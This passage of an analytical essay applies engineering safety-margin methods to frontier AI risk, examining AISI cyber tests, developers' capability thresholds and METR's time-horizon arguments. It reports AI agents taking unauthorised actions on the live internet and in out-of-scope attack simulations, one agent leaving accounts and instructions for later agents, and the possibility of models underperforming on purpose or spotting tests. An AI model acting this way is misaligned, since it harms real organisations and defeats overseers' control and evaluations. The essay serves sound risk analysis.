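where \(m\) is the number of runs per scenario and \(\rho\) is the correlation between them. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth only about 2,750, and the bound is roughly one in 900.

Anthropic's search for further break-ins by its models has a similar problem on a larger scale. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. All four occurred in evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet although their instructions said they were in a simulation. The ratio of four to 9.2 million, less than one in two million, is not a failure rate. To estimate one, Anthropic would need to know in how many runs a model could reach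 real targets and had been told they were simulated.

Trials also have to resemble real use. In late 2026 AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The same formula, applied to successes, gives 95% confidence that the success rate under those conditions is at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the same confidence that it is at least 76% for GPT-6 Astra.

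The success rate in AISI's test is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a real attacker could achieve. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and an error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test was conservative in these respects, because they made the task easier than a real attack. But AISI also said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so the test may also understate what an attacker could do.

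### From test results to deployment risk

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Nobody had authorised them to do so. As AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts, this happened in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, involving seven models. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be 4.0% to 14.6%. That pooled rate hides large differences between the models:

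| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

AISI would probably have found a different overall rate with a different mix of models. The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs influenced one another. AISI traced most of the actions to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Nobody knows how many of the ten runs would have gone wrong without that effort.

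AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents internet access and switching off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. Some prompts also contained errors that led agents to believe they could not complete the task without exceeding its scope. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access.

In September AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no live targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a simulated attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. The article does not give the number of runs, which is needed to calculate an interval. These percentages would fit 48 runs per model,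 for example, in which case the intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol.

The conditions in this test were also unusual. The classifiers were off again, and when Astra asked for permission, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI had first given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed its environment was simulated. This could have made it more likely to attack, because no one would be harmed, or less likely, because it suspected a test.

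Different conditions can even reverse the ranking of the models. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office work. AISI's 29.2% and OpenAI's results can all be correct, because each describes a different set of tasks. But a developer can't convert the AISI figure into a deployment rate by scaling it down by a fixed factor.

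To turn either AISI result into a deployment risk, a developer would need several more numbers. For tasks like those in the test, the expected number of serious harms per year is

\[
N \times s \times a \times b \times h,
\]

where \(N\) is the number of tasks that users give the model in a year, \(s\) is the share that resemble the test, \(a\) is the chance of an unsanctioned action in such a task, \(b\) is the chance that the action gets past the safeguards, and \(h\) is the chance that it then does serious harm. Suppose that users set 10 million tasks a year and one in 1,000 resembles the test. If \(a\) is 8%, the safeguards miss 5% of unsanctioned actions and 10% of those do serious harm, the result is four serious harms a year.

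Apart from the 8%, these numbers are invented. Across AISI's interval of 4.0% to 14.6%, the estimate varies only from two harms a year to about seven. But if one task in 100 resembles the test and the safeguards miss half of the actions, the estimate rises from 4 to 400. More runs of the same test would narrow the interval for \(a\) but would not reduce the larger uncertainties.

The developer could estimate \(s\) from usage records and \(b\) by repeating the test with the classifiers on. It would also have to remeasure \(a\) with the instructions and tools that customers use. Clearer instructions might lower \(a\), though in the September test Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had stated explicitly what was in scope.

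There is very little data on \(h\). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the ten runs in July. Even if those runs had been independent, ten harmless outcomes would only show, with 95% confidence, that \(h\) is below about 26%. In the most serious case, a person reviewing the agent's malicious code refused to accept it, and AISI says several attempts came close to succeeding. The September test had no real targets, so it provides no evidence about \(h\).

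## When the failure threshold itself is uncertain

Best estimate plus uncertainty works for a reactor because regulators have set a limit, 1,200°C, to compare the estimate with. That limit is a policy choice, and not every fuel rod would fail at exactly that temperature. AI developers have no agreed limit, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it makes a catastrophe possible. An analyst can still treat the failure threshold as a second uncertain quantity and work out how likely the system is to reach it.

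### Load and capacity

In engineering, the load is the demand on a system, and the capacity is the load at which the system fails. For a crane's cable, the load is the weight it holds, and the capacity is the weight that would break it. For an AI model, the load is how capable the model is, and the capacity is the failure threshold.

Suppose a crane lifts crates with a median weight of 10 tonnes, using a type of cable with a median breaking load of 20 tonnes. The safety factor is two. How often a crate breaks a cable also depends on how much the crates and the cables vary. If both quantities are lognormal and independent, the chance of failure is

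\[
P(\text{load} \ge \text{capacity}) = \Phi(-\beta), \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln(C_m/L_m)}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_C^2}},
\]

where \(L_m\) and \(C_m\) are the median load and capacity, \(\sigma_L\) and \(\sigma_C\) are the standard deviations of their natural logarithms, and \(\Phi\) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

The cable breaks when the logarithm of its capacity minus the logarithm of the load is zero or less. That difference is normally distributed with mean \(\ln(C_m/L_m)\) and variance equal to the sum of the variances of the two logarithms. So \(\beta\) is the number of standard deviations between the typical case and failure.

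A small \(\sigma\) is roughly a percentage. If \(\sigma_C\) is 0.1, about two-thirds of cables break within 10% of the median. With \(\sigma_L\) at 0.2,

\[
\beta = \frac{\ln 2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.1^2}} \approx 3.1,
\]

and the chance of failure is about one in 1,000. The table shows what happens if the breaking load is less certain and everything else stays the same.

| \(\sigma_C\) | Middle 90% of breaking loads | Chance of failure | Safety factor needed for one in 1,000 |
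|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 to 24 tonnes | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 to 46 tonnes | 10% | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 4 to 104 tonnes | 25% | 23 |

The safety factor is two in every row, but the chance of failure ranges from 0.1% to 25%. A developer who reports that a model is "a factor of two below the danger level" therefore tells readers little about the risk without also reporting how uncertain that level is.

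Measuring the load more precisely doesn't help much when the capacity is the main unknown. In the middle row, weighing every crate and limiting each to exactly 10 tonnes would reduce the chance of failure only from 9.9% to 8.3%. Similarly, running more tests on an AI model gives a better estimate of its capability but leaves the failure threshold as uncertain as before.

A proof test reduces uncertainty about capacity. If one of the cables in the middle row has already held 18 tonnes without damage, the chance that the next crate breaks it falls from 10% to below 0.3%, because few crates weigh that much. A record of past AI models without a catastrophe is a weaker test, like a cable's record of holding only light crates.

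The formula is also sensitive to its assumptions when the chance of failure is small. Replacing the lognormal distributions with normal ones of about the same spread changes the first row's chance of failure from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. Few people would have enough data on crates and cables to tell which distribution is right.

### Comparing the two distributions in a reactor

Idaho National Laboratory developed Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC) as part of a project on keeping American light-water reactors running. According to *Quantifying Safety Margin Using the Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC)* (2015), the method compares a distribution of loads with a distribution of capacities, instead of one value with a fixed limit. It then calculates the probability that the load equals or exceeds the capacity.

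An analyst could do this by simulating an accident many times, drawing a random capacity for each run, and counting the runs in which the load reaches that capacity. It is hard to know how many runs are enough. Engineers had used the method in pilot studies, but according to the 2015 paper there was little work on the statistical significance of the results. If the true chance of failure is one in 1,000, then 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of producing no failures. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 100,000 runs, which is impractical with a slow reactor code.

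The paper proposes two ways to put a confidence interval around the failure probability, so that an analyst can see how much running more simulations would improve the estimate's accuracy. The interval covers only sampling error. Suppose an analyst assumes \(\sigma_C\) is 0.1 for the crane's cables when it is really 0.5. A million simulated lifts would give a very precise estimate of 0.1%, but the true failure probability would be 10%.

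Analysts need fewer runs if they fit one curve to the loads and another to the capacities, then calculate how much the two overlap. But the curves overlap in their tails, where there are few results to fit, so the answer may depend mostly on the shape of curve the analysts chose.

A failure probability also doesn't show how far the system is from failing when it survives. Yu and colleagues therefore report both the chance of staying below their temperature limit and the average margin in the runs that do. This average leaves out how badly the other runs fail. If 83% of runs finish 200°C below the limit, the average is 200°C whether the remaining 17% exceed it by 1°C or by 1,000°C. Their limit is also fixed at a cautious 600°C, so the chance of staying below it may be quite different from the chance that the cladding survives.

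### Fragility curves

Earthquake engineers have long worked with uncertain thresholds. For each important part of a nuclear plant, they draw a fragility curve, which gives the chance that the part fails at each level of shaking. They usually measure shaking by peak ground acceleration, in units of \(g\), the acceleration due to gravity.

Engineers divide the uncertainty in the capacity into two parts. One part, \(\sigma_R\), is randomness. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a water tank differently, and the tank may survive only one of them. The other part, \(\sigma_U\), is the engineers' ignorance of how strong the tank is. Further tests or calculations can reduce \(\sigma_U\) but not \(\sigma_R\).

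From these the engineers calculate a cautious capacity called the HCLPF, for "high confidence of low probability of failure". It is the level of shaking at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5%:

\[
\text{HCLPF} = C_m\, e^{-1.645(\sigma_R+\sigma_U)}.
\]

A tank might have a median capacity of 1.0 \(g\), a \(\sigma_R\) of 0.25 and a \(\sigma_U\) of 0.35. The engineers first allow for their ignorance by lowering the median to a value they are 95% confident the true median exceeds, which is \(e^{-1.645 \times 0.35} \approx 0.56\,g\). They then allow for randomness by finding the shaking at which a tank with that median would fail 5% of the time, which is \(0.56 \times e^{-1.645 \times 0.25} \approx 0.37\,g\).

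This calculation stacks two cautious values, so the result is more cautious than either alone. If the engineers combine the two kinds of uncertainty into a single distribution, the chance that the tank fails at 0.37 \(g\) is about 1.1%, not 5%. But they apply the conservatism in one place, with a published formula, so a reader who knows the median and the two spreads can undo it and recover the best estimate. That isn't possible when several specialists have each added an unstated allowance. An engineer who used the HCLPF and also exaggerated the earthquake would again be stacking conservative assumptions in the ordinary way.

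The full curve is more useful than any single threshold for estimating the yearly risk. The engineer multiplies the frequency of each size of earthquake by the chance that an earthquake of that size destroys the tank, then adds the results. The frequencies here are invented.

| Peak acceleration | Earthquakes per million years | Chance that the tank fails | Failures per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
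| 0.3 \(g\) | 1,000 | 0.26% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 \(g\) | 100 | 12% | 11.7 |
| 1.2 \(g\) | 10 | 66% | 6.6 |
| Total | | | 21 |

More than half of the risk comes from the middle earthquake, which is well below the tank's median capacity. Assuming that the tank always fails above 1.0 \(g\) and never below it would leave only the largest earthquake and give 10 failures per million years, half the right answer. Assuming a sharp threshold at the HCLPF would give 110, about five times the right answer. The HCLPF is therefore a good way to show that a tank can withstand a given earthquake, but a poor substitute for the curve when estimating risk.

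Engineers can draw these curves because they have evidence about failure. They shake equipment on test platforms until it breaks, inspect plants after real earthquakes, and calculate stresses in materials whose strength they know. AI developers have no comparable record of models at or beyond the failure threshold for a catastrophe. They could ask experts for a median and a spread, but the resulting curve would describe the experts' opinions and could be wrong in ways no test had exposed.

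### Cliff edges and Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, but the water reached about 14 or 15. The ground around the first four reactors was about 10 metres above the sea, so water flooded the buildings and disabled the backup power supplies. The three reactors that had been running melted down.

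A 9-metre wave would also have exceeded the design height. It could have wrecked the seawater pumps near the shore, but the reactor buildings stood on ground high enough to keep it out. A wave somewhat over 10 metres would have got in. If an engineer had plotted the depth of water in the basements for every wave up to 9 metres, every point would have been zero, and any smooth curve through them would have predicted almost no flooding at 15 metres. Even a large amount of data from below such a threshold is little help in predicting what happens above it.

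Cliff edges often occur where several redundant protections look independent but share one limit. A plant has several backup generators because one might break down, and independent breakdowns rarely coincide. But at Fukushima, the generators or the switchgear that distributed their power stood low in buildings that flooded together.

The Safety Directors Forum considers conservatism most important where there are cliff edges. In its example of the radioactive liquid that varies from batch to batch, an analyst who uses the average activity may underestimate a dose or, worse, leave some accidents out of the safety case. This happens if the most active batches are so radioactive that they heat themselves, because they can then cause accidents that the average batch cannot. Raising the calculated dose by some percentage would not fix the omission.

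The Forum does not want every limit treated as a cliff edge, but an operator who relies on a building failing gradually in an earthquake should provide evidence that it will. The Forum worries more about under-conservatism with novel technology, because it may also fail in unusual ways. It adds that people modelling events that have never happened easily assume, without noticing, that equipment will still work or that staff can still use the control room.

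A fragility curve can slope gently even when the system itself has a very sharp failure threshold. This happens when nearly all the uncertainty is ignorance (\(\sigma_U\)) about where the threshold is. A 10% chance of failure then means a 10% chance that the system has already passed its threshold. Engineers assessing a sea wall know the wall's height but are unsure how high the waves will be. AI developers can measure the equivalent of wave height, but they are unsure of both its true value and the failure threshold.

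### How AI developers choose capability thresholds

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published policies on severe risks, and nine of those policies used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The thresholds come from threat models, which are plausible ways an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The European Union's code of practice says that risk levels should be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Both leave the choice of levels to developers.

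Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum set of capabilities the model would need. If the analysis is right, this threshold is at the low end of where failure could begin. But there may be an easier route that the company did not foresee. Anthropic's models, for example, got into real organisations through weak passwords rather than sophisticated exploits.

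The definitions are also hard to turn into measurements. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No test score corresponds directly to either description, so staff have to decide which score to treat as equivalent.

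Thresholds for the automation of AI research show how much depends on judgement. The companies are worried about roughly the same danger, that AI systems will speed up AI development until people can no longer manage the risks, but they have set different thresholds. In the table, Anthropic's thresholds come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and OpenAI's are for its upper level, "Critical".

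| Developer | Threshold for automation | Threshold for faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | "Substantially" faster than in the past |
| OpenAI | A superhuman research agent | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months |

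For each company, meeting either condition is enough to cross a threshold, though Google DeepMind treats the two as separate levels. Unlike an earthquake engineer's threshold, none of these definitions comes with a spread or a stated level of confidence. Nobody has evidence to show whether the danger begins at twice the usual rate of progress, which would make OpenAI's figure of five times too high, or only at five times, which would make Anthropic's figure conservative.

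OpenAI calls its speed test a "lagging indicator" because it can only confirm a change that has already happened. Three months at five times the 2024 rate would produce fifteen months' worth of 2024 progress before anyone could be sure the model had crossed the threshold. A test like this allows no margin, so in practice any advance warning has to come from the other condition, the research agent.

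Companies also move their thresholds. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models with a certain ability to survive and spread without human help. In October 2024 it decided that such models would not need them, and made the ability a checkpoint for further testing instead. It revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The July revision specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

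These changes may all be improvements, and a developer that never revised its thresholds would be ignoring what it had learned. But a capability threshold is a company decision, unlike the breaking load of a cable, which stays the same however an engineer defines it. A safety case that measures a model's distance from a capability threshold therefore needs a further argument that the failure threshold is no lower than the capability threshold.

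### Warning levels, test intervals and buffers

A developer can allow for some of this uncertainty by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, which are meant to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the "safety buffer" to be adequate, the company can test more often or change the alert thresholds.

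When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model still appears far from that level, the company may update the alert threshold as part of its response. This is reasonable when a better test shows that the first one was too easy. But a company that does this for one model after another could use up the buffer without ever deciding to, just as nuclear engineers used up a conservatism by citing it against each new problem. In the first version of its framework, which is no longer in force, Google DeepMind said it would pause or take extra measures, such as more precise tests, if a model reached an evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready.

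In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks below the critical levels. One concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. A model reaches that level when, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. This test is cautious, much as the HCLPF is, because the company does not need to show that the model is dangerous before acting. The more evidence the company requires to rule out the risk, the more cautious the test is.

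OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means that it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. For automated research, OpenAI presents High partly as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the security and oversight it would need at Critical.

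OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. An internal group then makes a holistic judgement, and can ask experts to study the model more closely. The company treats its test results as a lower bound on what users may eventually get out of a model, and begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. If it suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, it can use a conservative upper bound on the model's honest results. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the standard of doubt to a real model, Astra, concluding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities.

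Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The company dropped the figure in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes to the policy that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

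Whether a buffer is big enough depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. If effective compute grows by a factor \(G\) each year and the developer tests every \(t\) years, a buffer \(B\) lasts until the next test only if

\[
G^{\,t} \le B.
\]

Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, because computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, effective compute triples in six months, so a sixfold buffer is ample for a developer who tests twice a year. If the rate of progress doubles, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years of progress into one, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. The model would then exceed the buffer after about five months, before the next test. The thresholds for automated research are supposed to detect this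 kind of acceleration.

Errors in the tests also shrink the buffer. If weak elicitation makes a model appear to have half its real effective compute, a sixfold buffer becomes threefold and lasts only six months even at the ordinary rate. Testing more often does not always help, because rushed tests can be worse. When Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer, it also lengthened its test interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

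Anthropic's current policy has neither the buffer nor a fixed list of tests. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model used only internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds before the one for automated research.

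### Capabilities that appear inside the buffer

A buffer gives warning only if capability rises fairly smoothly towards the threshold. If a dangerous ability can appear all at once, a model may be safely below the alert threshold in one test and past the critical level in the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its misalignment assessment, noting that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". In 2024 the company considered its lack of a buffer a minimal risk because improvements were fairly smooth at the time, though it expected that it might later need quantitative predictions.

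Researchers disagree about how sudden the jumps are. In 2022 a group from Google and several universities reported that language models did no better than chance at some tasks until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Stanford researchers replied in 2023 that much of the effect came from the scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that steadily gets more digits right will seem to learn arithmetic suddenly. With partial credit, the improvement often looks smooth.

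The same thing happens when a task has many steps. If a model has to complete 32 steps in a row and succeeds at each with the same independent probability, its chance of finishing the task is that probability raised to the power of 32.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A developer who measured only completed tasks would see almost no successes until the model succeeded at about 90% of steps, and then a rapid rise. In AISI's September tests, unauthorised attacks rose from 6.3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.2% for Astra, which could look like a jump of this sort. If an attack took 20 such steps, raising the success rate at each step from 87% to 94% would be enough to produce that increase. The steps were surely not equally hard, and the results also depend on whether a model attempted an attack, so this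 calculation shows only that gradual improvement could produce such figures.

The scoring argument is reassuring about forecasting but not about harm. An attacker may gain nothing until all 32 steps succeed, so the danger can rise as sharply as the score for the whole task. The developer has warning only if it also measures success on the separate steps and bases its alert threshold on those measurements. In the table, an alert set at 80% success per step would go off while the model was still completing fewer than one task in 1,000.

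This works only for abilities that someone has broken down into steps. It also assumes that the buffer is measured in the right quantity. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a model could stay within a buffer set in training compute and still gain abilities the buffer was meant to guard against. Better scaffolding can have the same effect after release, with no new training.

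## METR's margin arguments, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has judged several models safe by estimating how far they were from being able to cause a catastrophe. It measures that distance with the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The approach resembles best estimate plus uncertainty, but no regulator has set a limit in hours to compare the estimate with.

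To measure a time horizon, METR gives a model about 170 software tasks, most of which human contractors have also done against the clock. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length \(t\):

\[
P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},
\]

where \(h\) is the time horizon and \(k\) is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model can still complete some tasks beyond its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and completed tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time. These two figures imply a \(k\) of about 0.8, and the curve then gives the model roughly a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

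### The argument for GPT-5

In its August 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR argued that the threats it was worried about required capabilities well beyond those of current systems, that GPT-5 fell short of them by a reasonable margin, and that nothing else METR knew about the model undermined the measurement.

METR defined the threats by their outcomes. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers by more than ten times, or otherwise sets off a rapid increase in AI capabilities. Another was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of humans and keep others from shutting them down. METR also considered whether GPT-5 could sabotage the company that built it. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes.

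According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also caught many cases of cheating. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

METR extended the conclusion to further "incremental" development, which it defined as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. This limit is hard to use because a developer can't tell whether an improvement is small enough until it has built and tested the model. METR later decided to define these limits by inputs such as time and computing power, to avoid circularity.

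### Projecting six months past GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR made a similar argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which was consistent with both the long-run trend of doubling every seven months and the more recent trend of doubling every four. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects every model similarly. METR could therefore be more confident that the model was a modest improvement on GPT-5 than that its horizon was close to 162 minutes.

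METR also wanted to cover the models that OpenAI might build over the next six months, because a model can speed up research or escape before its release. It resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a starting horizon and a rate of growth. METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used equally capable models internally 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most other ways of extrapolating would give an upper bound below 20 hours.

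Sampling the starting horizon and the growth rate together avoids some stacking of conservative assumptions. The projection covers about seven months of growth, including the 60 days. At the faster of the two trends, the horizon would grow 3.4-fold in that time, so the best estimate would reach about 9 hours and the top of the interval about 20 hours.

METR then had to argue that a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous. Such a model would still fail about half the time at tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and more often at longer ones. METR expected the model's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long. To make researchers ten times faster, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. If checking the AI's code takes researchers more than a tenth as long as writing it themselves would have, that work speeds up less than tenfold, however fast the AI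 is. Rogue replication would require AI systems to work reliably while law enforcement and fraud investigators tried to stop them.

METR also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it on two tasks that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. All five attempts at each task failed. Ten independent failures would put the success rate below 26% with 95% confidence, but ten attempts at only two tasks give much less information about long tasks in general.

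### Which assumptions had evidence

The conclusion that the risk was low depended on several assumptions. METR could test some of them and took OpenAI's word for others.

| Assumption | METR's own evidence | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are a rough upper bound on real-world ability | Experience with earlier AI agents and a study of programmers | Nothing listed |
| Progress stays on trend | Several years of data, but only about eight months of making forecasts | The model's abilities fit the growth in training compute |
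| The model is not hiding its abilities | No sign of it in 81 transcripts | It had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| METR got the best out of the model | Two alternative scaffolds did worse | It had shared any method known to improve performance drastically |
| OpenAI's internal models are not far ahead | None; METR chose the 60 days as an allowance | Confidential information that METR found reassuring |

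OpenAI also said that it knew of no evidence against METR's main results, that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true without independently verifying them. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

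METR had good reasons to treat benchmarks as an upper bound. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In METR's early-2025 study, AI gave experienced programmers little or no productivity benefit, even on short tasks. Later data from inside AI companies also support this view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from the companies' figures that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. He puts these lengths at 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates. He adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to account for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

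The gap may be smaller for the work that worries METR. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but doing much worse at strategic judgement and stealth. Much of AI research is engineering with easily checked results. Benchmarks may therefore be a looser upper bound for rogue replication than for research automation.

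Progress was faster than some METR staff expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. METR's estimate had risen from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it's unclear how much of the increase was real.

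METR's check for deliberate underperformance was limited. Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from research tasks of the kind used to measure capability. If those 31 were independent, finding no underperformance in them would be compatible with a rate of up to about 9%. The monitor that helped review them had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, which raises the limit to about 12%. Neither figure accounts for a model that underperforms without mentioning it in its reasoning.

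The projected horizon also depends heavily on the size of OpenAI's internal lead. At the faster trend, a lead of eight months instead of two would have multiplied it by 2.8, from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 38 hours. METR says confidential information from OpenAI supported its bound of 20 hours, but readers cannot check this.

### The chance that a model has passed the threshold

METR's November report compares the projected horizon with "what we consider necessary" for catastrophe, without giving that level in hours. To see what the margin is worth, suppose that the failure threshold has a median of 40 hours and that there is a 95% chance that it lies within a factor of four of that, between 10 and 160 hours. These figures are invented. The load is the model's time horizon, and its interval of 75 to 350 minutes gives its spread:

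\[
\sigma_L = \frac{\ln(350/75)}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.39, \qquad
\sigma_C = \frac{\ln 4}{1.96} \approx 0.71.
\]

The formula for load and capacity then gives

\[
\beta = \frac{\ln(40/2.7)}{\sqrt{0.39^2+0.71^2}} \approx 3.3,
\]

and the chance that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed the threshold is about 0.04%. If the threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten instead of four, the chance is about 1.5%. The measurement of the model is the same in both cases, and so is the 15-fold margin, but the chance is about 35 times higher.

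The calculation also assumes that the measurement is valid. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is badly misleading, perhaps because the model was hiding its abilities, and that if it is, there is a 10% chance that the model has passed the threshold. The total chance that the model has passed the threshold is then about 0.5%, even with the narrower range for the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the measurement is misleading.

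A 15-fold margin is about 3.9 doublings. A developer would use it up in about 16 months at one doubling every four months, or in a little over two years at one every seven months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much closer to the invented threshold. In 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the median is 16 hours, the chance that the model had passed the threshold is about 14% when the threshold is uncertain by a factor of four, and about 23% when the factor is ten. METR gave 16 hours as a minimum, so the median could well be higher. If it is 22 hours, near the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, the chances rise to about 24% and 31%.

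The margin measured from 16 hours was only 1.3 doublings, or about five months at the faster trend. Mythos Preview also exceeded the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected as a worst case. METR had made that projection for OpenAI's models, so this result doesn't prove it wrong. But a developer that relied on a similar margin for the whole industry would have had much less time than it expected.

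### How the choice of tasks and scoring changes the result

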